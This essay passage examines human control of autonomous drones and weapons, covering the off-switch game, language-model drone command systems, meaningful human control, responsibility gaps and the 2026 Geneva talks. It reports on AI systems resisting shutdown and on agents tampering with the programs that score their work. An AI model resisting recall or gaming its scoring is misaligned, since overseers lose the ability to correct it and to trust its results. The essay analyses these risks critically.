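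Making every robot very unsure of itself would have drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less useful work, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Their game also includes no penalty for waiting. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars asked for help and waited as designed, which blocked an ambulance and fire engines.

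### Why a route planner does not resist

The main objection to Hamilton's story is that ordinary robots don't make this calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the view that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. They answer with Steve Omohundro's argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the game, had put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

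That reply applies only to software that can represent its own shutdown and compare the consequences. The planner on the rescue drone scores the hut, the ford and the scree, but not the rescuer or the chance that she will call the drone back. To get the 80 and the 100 in the first calculation, the planner would need an estimate of how likely a recall is, a prediction of how its own actions change that likelihood, and an action that does change it. An ordinary route planner has none of these. When the rescuer presses "return", other code replaces the objective with "fly home", and the planner computes a route home the same way it computed one to the hut.

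A machine that learns by trial and error is a harder case, because nobody needs to write a model of the operator into it. If interruptions during training lower its score, and it can do something to reduce them, training may reinforce that behaviour. Designers can guard against this. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that, with some limits on how often people interrupt, certain learning methods reach the same behaviour as they would without interruptions.

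Designers can also keep the recall function separate from the software that chooses the drone's actions. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft always carry a second computer, programmed with older techniques, that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. With this design, a recall doesn't depend on the first computer's scores being right, though a cheap attack drone may not carry a second computer.

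### A language model between the operator and the robots

The objection is weaker when a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, interprets the operator's order. Such a model has learned from human writing, including writing about commanders, disobedience and machines that refuse to shut down. Unlike a route planner, it can represent an operator who may call off the mission. Its ability to act on this depends on how much of the robot it controls, which varies widely among recent systems.

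*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model very little control. Speech-recognition software transcribes the operator's order, and a language model small enough to run on a local computer turns the text into a form. The form records an action, a drone or team, any details such as a location, and a confidence score. The model must choose from 13 actions, including "survey", "land" and "abort", or mark the order as unknown. Separate software then assigns the tasks. The model can misunderstand a recall order, but it can't organise resistance to one because it can only fill in the form.

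The system often misunderstood orders when the researchers tested it with synthetic speech in 11 accents. With clean audio, the version that corrects for similar-sounding words got both the action and the drone right for 70 per cent of orders, compared with 51 per cent without the correction. With background noise, the figures were 63 and 42 per cent. The system identified the drone less reliably than the action, partly because it transcribed "two" as "too" and "red" as "read". Not every error would send a drone to the wrong place, because the system asks the operator to repeat or confirm an order when its confidence is low.

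Critical orders such as "abort" need confirmation even when confidence is high. This prevents a misheard word from ending a mission, but it delays a real recall. If the confirmation takes three seconds, a drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers another 60 metres. The researchers' measure of catastrophic failure counts critical orders that the system carried out by mistake, but not a real "abort" that it missed. That may be the right priority for a survey drone, but missing a real "abort" is probably worse than carrying one out by mistake when the drone is armed.

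*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) gives the model more freedom by having it write a behaviour tree, a branching plan that sets out what robots should do and under which conditions. A conventional program then checks the tree and rejects any action that isn't on an approved list. After extra training on 2,063 artificial examples, the model produced an acceptable tree for 72 per cent of 50 test orders, up from none. When its instructions also included two worked examples, the rate was 98 per cent.

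A tree can pass the check and still not do what the user ordered. For example, one test order was to detect a target and stop moving after reaching it. A tree that stops the robots as soon as they detect the target would pass, because it uses only approved actions. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that their scores do not establish that a tree matches what the user meant, and that the system does not yet prove that a plan is safe to run.

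In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the robots' code but never commands them directly. A user shows a hand gesture and describes what the robots should do in response. The robots then run the finished code, and the user controls them by gesture. If the code won't compile, the system rejects it and has the model correct it without involving the user. The model's instructions also forbid it to ask the user for feedback on the code. This spares an untrained user from dealing with code, but she will only discover a misunderstanding when the robots move.

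In *SkySim* (2026), a general-purpose model chooses the destinations itself. It receives the drones' current positions and an order such as "form a triangle around the center", and returns a set of coordinates for each drone. The order doesn't specify the triangle's size, so the model decides. It is instructed to keep every drone at least half a metre above the ground, but valid coordinates can still put a drone in the wrong place. A person watching the simulated drones rearrange themselves has only seconds to notice such a mistake, compared with the days engineers had to check the AI-planned route for Perseverance.

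*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes software that leaves a language model in charge during the mission. The user states an objective, and the model, which can use other software, pursues it by exchanging data and commands with the drones in real time. In simulations of four missions with six models, planning tools and automatic safeguards made the system much more reliable. The off-switch calculation matters most in this arrangement, because a recall would reach the drones through the same model that is pursuing the objective. Giving the operator a separate way to stop the drones would be sensible.

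In evaluations, some software agents have tampered with the program that scores their work instead of doing the task. That is a good reason not to give such a model live control of a robot if its instructions are the only restraint. But those agents were not controlling robots, and their tampering is not evidence that a planner limited to ranking places would resist a recall.

### Carrying out a bad order exactly

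Hamilton's imaginary trainers made their first mistake when they gave the drone points for destroying sites, although they wanted it to destroy only the sites that the operator approved. In most faults of this kind, the machine doesn't resist human control. It pursues the objective it was given, which differs from what the operator meant.

Suppose the mountain rescuer tells her drone to search as much of the valley as possible in 40 minutes. It can cover 2 hectares of open meadow a minute, but only a quarter of a hectare of woodland, where it has to fly slowly to see between the trees. So it searches 80 hectares of meadow. The rescue team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the walker is in the meadow, and a 60 per cent chance that he is in a 10-hectare wood, which the drone could have searched in the same time.

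If the rescuer recalled this drone after five minutes, it would come straight home. But the display shows the searched area growing faster than she had hoped, so she has little reason to use even a perfect off switch until she asks why the drone hasn't been near the trees.

Better speech recognition wouldn't have helped the rescuer either. Ameri and colleagues' system asks questions when an order is unclear, but "search as much of the valley as possible" is clear. A confidence score wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it measures how well the software has interpreted the words. She could have caught the mistake by asking to see the planned route before take-off, or avoided it by telling the drone to search where the walker was most likely to be.

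## The tracking and tracing account of meaningful human control

The drone that spent 40 minutes over the meadow did exactly what the rescuer ordered, and she could have recalled it at any moment. But in one sense she had poor control of it, because its search did not follow her reason for sending it out, which was to find the walker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to make this sense of control precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats were already using about weapons without a detailed theory of what it meant.

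On this account, a person can control a machine without steering it, even from far away and through other people and layers of software. Somebody at the console may have no meaningful control, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. The account sets two conditions, and a system must meet both.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold her to account for them.

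### Where the two conditions come from

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both conditions from philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of human responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see a good reason to go out and help an injured stranger, yet stay indoors. His own mind keeps him there, and his reason for going out doesn't change what he does. If a robot is part of the mechanism through which people act, an operator whose robot can't respond to good reasons is in much the same position as this man.

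The account bases the factual side of tracking on Robert Nozick's argument that a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. It gives the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier sorted new photographs correctly, but it was detecting the snow behind the wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough to establish tracking, because one also has to know what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

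Tracing extends an ordinary idea about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is still responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. With a robot, someone other than the operator, such as an engineer or the official who bought it, may have made the earlier choice.

### Two rescue teams with the same drone

Suppose one mountain rescue team orders its drone to search where a missing walker is most likely to be, and another orders the same model to cover as much of the valley as possible.

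| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| If the walker were probably in the wood, would the drone search there? | Yes, it goes to the likeliest ground first | No, it stays over open ground, which it covers faster |
| If a rescue helicopter entered the valley, would the drone keep clear? | Yes, it receives the helicopter's position and lands | No, nobody gave it any data about other aircraft |
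| If the rescuer learned that the walker was hurt and could not have gone far, could she redirect the search? | Yes, she can change the estimates in flight | No, the settings are fixed until the drone lands |
| Does one person understand the planner and accept responsibility for it? | Yes, the colleague who set its penalties and tested it on past searches | No, its programmer thinks this is the team's job, and the team overestimates the software |

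The first team's drone passes both tests, at least in these circumstances, although nobody steers it. The second team's drone fails both. It might still find the walker if he happened to be in the meadow, but only by luck, as with the classifier.

The failure of tracing in the last row is based on a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commander is responsible for using it properly. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and nobody in this example does both.

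Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard meaningful human control as necessary for acceptable use of a machine, but not sufficient. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, they count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it passes both tests: it does what she wants, and she is plainly to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Their account is an answer to a problem that Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described. His argument runs roughly as follows:

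1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they can't have enough if they can't predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
3. For some of what such a machine does, it is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible.

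He thought society would not give these machines up, because they do work that simpler machines cannot.

Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how difficult it was to cross, then uses these records to judge new ground. The vehicle drives into a hole, although the operator didn't send it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gained on Mars.

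The second premise does not fit every robot. Perseverance's engineers loosened its slope limits themselves, and the rescue drone scores places with numbers that people entered. The premise fits better if an army retrains its drones' recognition software during an operation, as Scaleout proposes. Even then, somebody chose to send out a machine that was still learning and would make mistakes, and that choice matters most for tracing. Matthias acknowledged in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without proper warnings, but he treated this as a different point.

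Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew the stronger conclusion that using autonomous weapons is unethical. He argues that a war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, and asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He considers the designers, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine. The more autonomous the weapon, he argues, the less reasonable it is to blame the designers or the officer. Blaming the officer anyway would sometimes make them entirely responsible for actions "over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the passage containing this point the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.

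Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible, because armies already divide responsibility among ranks. An officer's responsibility depends largely on how far their choices determine what happens. An officer who launches a Harpy has chosen the types of radar it will attack and the area it will search, so they seem to have had some control over the result. Sparrow's argument is more persuasive when the weapon itself determines what to attack.

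Longo (2026) reports in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to others, no public body that explains it to citizens, or nobody with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. The last gap is perhaps the most useful for a rescue team to look for, because the team can close it before anyone gets hurt.

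### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often find someone to blame, whether or not the blame is fair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for someone who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

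One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and this stalled the aircraft.

The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to correct. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through his own stick what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

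French investigators listed training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots' errors. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023, finding some imprudence but no definite causal link to the crash. In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that the judges called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", and that both companies said they would appeal. If the ruling stands, the blame will have shifted from the pilots to the companies.

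Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. By the time the public heard about it, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the period right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

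In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her. Volvo's safety features would probably have braked in time, but they were off because Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

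A person in a moral crumple zone may have made a real mistake. The driver had been looking down shortly before the crash, the Air France pilot pulled the wrong way, and the Waymo agent answered "No" about the school bus in Austin. If blaming them is unjust, it is because their mistake is treated as the whole cause.

### Deciding each attack, or setting limits beforehand

Some critics of autonomous weapons would deny that control can work from such a distance. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Mary Ellen O'Connell, a lawyer, hold that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. The Holy See goes further and considers it wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. This objection isn't about accuracy, so a better recognition model would not answer it.

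A rule requiring one human decision per attack would permit Auterion's attack on the tank in Maryland but forbid the Swedish test drone from choosing its own target, which makes the rule easier to apply than tracking. But an operator can make a near-time decision without understanding it, as the Patriot crews' failure to use their veto suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore don't accept that being present at the moment of attack is enough.

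The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that a commander can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. The weapon will then operate only where it can be expected to act as intended, and a commander who launches it without following the procedures is culpable. In his view, somebody is responsible either way, even if no human takes part in the attack.

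Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can take place earlier and further away. They doubt existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring she does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes its range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general who approves the drone's use without good answers to these questions has followed the procedure but would fail the tracing test.

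### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, bases a different argument on how badly people sometimes behave in war. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed a target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. The robot also feels no anger about a dead comrade. He cites a US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

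Arkin proposed that such a robot carry an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. He thought robots might eventually break those laws less often than soldiers do, and that armies would then have a moral reason to use them.

This is a serious argument, and pointing out that machines make mistakes is not enough to answer it. But a governor can only apply a rule to facts it has. It would block an attack on a crew that had surrendered only if the robot could recognise a surrender, and none of the software modules that Scaleout describes does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 could not reliably distinguish civilians from civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting. No public comparison under battlefield conditions has shown whether later machines can do so better than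 frightened soldiers.

Suppose Arkin is right, and robots commit 20 unlawful killings where soldiers would have committed 100. Then 80 people are alive because of the robots. Sparrow could still object that nobody can justly be held responsible for the 20 deaths. That objection does not seem to outweigh 80 lives, but it is a good reason to make somebody accountable for the robots before using them.

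### Soldiers as a comparison

People comfortable with command through objectives often point out that officers already work this way. An officer tells a sergeant to hold a bridge until morning and leaves the sergeant to decide how, and nobody thinks she has lost control of her troops. If this is acceptable with people, it might seem arbitrary to object to it with machines.

The sergeant, however, understands why the officer wants the bridge. If the first vehicles to arrive were full of refugees, the sergeant would let them cross even if the order didn't mention refugees. A soldier told to search as much of the valley as possible would probably have started with the wood, or asked. A language model can infer some of this unstated purpose, but the systems tested so far still misunderstand plain orders.

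Armies also expect soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders, so an officer who wants to massacre civilians needs the cooperation of other people, some of whom may refuse. Engineers can build a similar check into a machine, such as a geofence or Arkin's governor. But these block only what somebody anticipated, and anyone who can change the settings can remove them.

Finally, a court can punish a soldier who commits a crime. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that with a robot there may be no appropriate subject of punishment. This also affects the officer. When a sergeant commits a crime against orders, the sergeant carries most of the blame, and the officer answers for failing to prevent or punish it. When a drone does the equivalent, there is no sergeant to blame, so an investigator has to look at who chose the drone, set its limits and tested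 it.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser also argue that a soldier can act for the right reasons and a machine can't, and that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules for a machine to follow. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and contends that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. A civilian whom a drone spares has little reason to care about its motives. Understanding, refusal and punishment do affect whether the drone spares her, so the comparison with soldiers fails mainly on those points.

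Machines do have one advantage in this comparison, because an army can run the same software through thousands of simulated situations before using it, which it can't do with a sergeant. A drone that passes will behave the same way in the same conditions unless its software is random or still learning. Testing helps only if the simulations include the situations that matter.

### How much tracking is enough

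The most common complaint about the tracking test is that it is vague, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede much of this. Applying the test requires deciding whose reasons count, which of those reasons are relevant, and how reliably the system must respond to them. People who disagree about morality will disagree about these questions too, and may then reach different verdicts on the same machine.

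The rescue drone's camera, for example, would spot the walker four times out of five, which seems adequate because the drone can pass over the same ground again. Almost everyone would reject a weapon that detected a child near its target only four times out of five. The tracking test does not specify how reliable either machine's detection must be.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found that the word "reasons" is ambiguous in the account. When a commander deliberately orders an unlawful attack, the weapon counts as tracking because it follows her reasons. Elsewhere, tracking requires a response to the *relevant moral* reasons, which would include the reasons not to attack. Designers would need to resolve this ambiguity before they could put the account into practice, because an engineer testing a drone needs to know which reasons it should respond to.

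Tracking is difficult to measure even when everyone agrees on the standard, because it concerns what the system would do in situations that have not happened. Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a drone misidentifies fewer than one vehicle in 1,000. The drone would have to identify about 3,000 vehicles in a row without a mistake (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is just under 0.05). Those vehicles would also have to be a fair sample of what the drone will encounter. A trial with 3,000 tanks in a desert would provide very little evidence of how well the drone identifies white pickups in Florida.

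Tracing is easier to check, since one can ask who understands the system and question them, but it can also be hard to satisfy. A drone may combine one company's aircraft, another's recognition model and a third's radio, and perhaps nobody understands how they work together. Longo's version of the condition allows a responsible institution, rather than an individual, to have this understanding. This is more realistic for large systems, and the French appeals court was willing to convict two companies. But it also makes it easier for each employee to assume that a colleague is taking care of the problem.

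### From philosophy to design requirements

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven advised designers that people can help a machine meet the tracking condition by changing its surroundings so that situations it can't handle don't arise. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could have a separate lane. A rescue team could agree with the helicopter crew that the drone and the helicopter won't fly in the valley at the same time, which is cheaper than teaching the drone to avoid helicopters and probably safer. To meet the tracing condition, they recommended better training and licensing, along with research into whether people can do what the design expects of them.

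In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers could look for. First, people should explicitly define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. Second, the humans and the software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. Third, nobody should bear more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify, which directly protects against moral crumple zones. Fourth, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible.

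Longo's review of existing research, published in November 2026, is the most detailed recent attempt to apply these ideas to groups of robots. Longo, of Tilburg University, wrote it for a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services. He concludes that control over a swarm "is made by conditions, not by a human in the loop". The conditions include what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether operators can challenge or override the software, and how their organisation judges their decisions afterwards. He presents his recommendations as working hypotheses, and the review doesn't show that they improve control.

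Longo would let a swarm search, map and detect hazards on its own. People would keep the authority to decide whom to rescue first, how much risk rescuers should take, and what to do in exceptional cases. He also assigns duties by role. Engineers must make the display show the software's uncertainty, operators monitor the swarm and decide when to intervene, commanders set the mission's objectives and limits, and the organisation provides training and procedures.

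He applies this to drones that assess casualties from the air. In one study, a drone's heart rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and it got no usable result from a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected its performance. If the screen reduces this to a category and a confidence score, the operator is asked to approve the category without seeing why it might be wrong. If the casualty then dies, the log records that the operator approved it.

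Some designs would also transfer tasks from the operator to the swarm while she is working. They estimate how tired or overloaded she is from signals such as heart rate and brain activity. Such a system could use readings from the chest strap that measured the OFFSET commanders' workload to take decisions away from them. This might well prevent errors, but an operator who can't see why the software has taken over will find it hard to object. Longo wants operators to be able to understand and override these changes, and the organisation to limit its other uses of the data.

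Longo criticises accounts that equate responsibility with control, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, for assuming an ideal operator who always knows what is happening and can always intervene. This seems a little unfair, since they accept that the person in control may be an engineer who finished work years earlier. But a designer who reads them quickly could conclude that naming one well-informed person is enough, and he is right that this person also needs a usable screen and enough time.

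Longo recommends that a log record the reasons available to the operator at the time as well as what she approved. In the mountain valley, an ordinary log would record that the rescuer let the drone fly to the hut. A better one would also record that her screen did not show the scree slope, where the walker was twice as likely to be, or show that the planner had ruled it out for being one minute over the limit.

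## Weapon rules in Geneva and Washington

An army has less reason to accept a limit if its enemies may ignore it, so governments have spent more than a decade trying to agree on common rules for autonomous weapons. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The United States has also had its own rules since 2012, in a Pentagon directive. Both the Geneva talks and the directive have to address cases where an operator sets an objective for a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit.

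### How "meaningful human control" reached Geneva

UN special rapporteurs and civil society groups raised the first public concerns, and formal talks among states followed, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025). Article 36, a small British organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, and several governments adopted it when the talks began in 2014. The phrase was useful partly because it was vague, which let governments agree that a human should control autonomous weapons without agreeing on what those weapons were.

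The American delegation preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's directive, to language about human control. People usually think of control as something a person has while the weapon is operating, whereas a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then leave the weapon alone.

In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2025 the group's draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records a question about whether this phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Critics noticed that the draft no longer contained the word "meaningful", and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office,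 lists a side event at the group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that the other 127 support. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" this rule against progress (Human Rights Watch (2026)). An advantage of the rule is that any text that passes has the consent of the countries that build and use many of these weapons. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines gave up on consensus and wrote a separate treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

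### The definition of September 2026

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their report on Friday 4 September (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates probably differ because in den Bosch proposed that the experts "stop the clock" and meet again at 7:30 p.m., according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last formal session before adoption. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic custom by which a meeting that runs past midnight still officially takes place on its last scheduled day.

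*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that the group's June draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition in the final version, so whether a weapon meets it depends on the weapon's abilities rather than its designers' purpose. This seems to rule out the argument that an anti-radar drone isn't "lethal" because its makers meant it to destroy equipment.

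In den Bosch also explained that a weapon is still an autonomous weapon if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects in that category to attack. The Harpy and the Swedish test drone would both count. But the text treats a "specific group of targets" differently. He defined this as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that attacks only such a group apparently falls outside the definition.

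This distinction is sensible, but it leaves a gap. Suppose a commander sees 12 vehicles on a road and orders a drone to attack "that column". She has identified the formation, so the drone may fall outside the definition, even though its software chooses which of the 12 to hit. If one of them is an ambulance that joined a few minutes earlier, the software could select it as the target.

A definition based on capability could also cover more weapons than some governments would like. Auterion's technology could reportedly give a drone one setting that waits for approval and another that doesn't. The chair's explanation suggests that such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon in both settings. The text's definition is a working one, however, and could still change.

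### What the text requires of people

The report affirms that control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law, and it lists measures for exercising them. It does not appear to require a person to approve each attack. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that it reads the references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standard and not requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under this reading, a weapon could also perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier.

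Türkiye's reading would let an operator set an objective, launch the weapon and stop watching. One country's statement doesn't bind the others, but no other delegation asked to speak when In den Bosch invited further comments. He was trying to finish that night, so the delegations may have stayed silent only because they were tired.

Human Rights Watch says the final text no longer refers to design, development or ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The scope also narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law, the part that governs how armies fight. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

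On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a draft from which he had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. He kept another paragraph, although some delegations objected that its terms had no agreed legal meaning. These were apparently the four terms on predictability and other matters. If so, they were removed during the final day and a half.

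The public remarks that Thursday gave little warning of this. The Swiss delegate said that the draft was already the minimum and that further deletions would endanger the whole package. The American delegate thought the draft did well on two of the three tests the Swiss had proposed, and called the remaining work on the law "a technical exercise". Russia's delegate wanted some fine-tuning. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Washington had sought flexibility, including on human judgment. These accounts make it likely that the United States and Russia were behind much of the weakening, but they don't show who asked for each change.

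An operator who sets only an objective relies heavily on the qualities that the text no longer mentions. If she can't predict what a weapon will do with her order, she doesn't know what she is authorising. Traceability would help an investigator find out afterwards why the weapon chose a particular vehicle. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement preserves part of the idea, but a commander could understand a weapon in general and still have no record of what it did on a particular occasion.

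### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. Before the conference that opened on 16 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

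Instead, the members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the decision does not commit them to one by any date.

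Campaigners and news reports gave several figures for the support for binding rules, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| When | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW members | Moving to negotiations on the basis of the experts' text |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 members | Moving to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | A UN resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument |
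| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The August count comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, and the September count from Human Rights Watch. The 98 is the coalition's own count at the midpoint of the conference (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Khaama Press, citing Reuters, gives about 100. The gap between 163 and 98 may mean that many governments will support negotiating an "instrument" as long as no one specifies that it must be binding. Still, 70 of 128 members is 55 per cent, so an ordinary majority vote could have started negotiations in September.

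Accounts of who prevented this in November differ slightly. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) cites an AP report that advocates blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States. A News says the two countries "reportedly" opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. None of the three outlets says which country resisted more.

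Russia had stated its opposition most plainly. In September its delegate said there was no convincing argument for more restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. That doesn't show that Russia did more than the United States to block a treaty, because much of the bargaining took place in private. Stop Killer Robots complained that the conference had excluded civil society and observers from many discussions, so outsiders may never learn who objected to what.

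### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has since 2021 proposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban two kinds, those whose effects people can't adequately predict and those aimed at people. For the rest, they would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also keep the weapons away from civilians and require a human supervisor who can intervene and switch them off.

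The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked the group to add a ban on weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because some of them may be wounded or surrendering. It also feared that police forces would adopt these weapons, or that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

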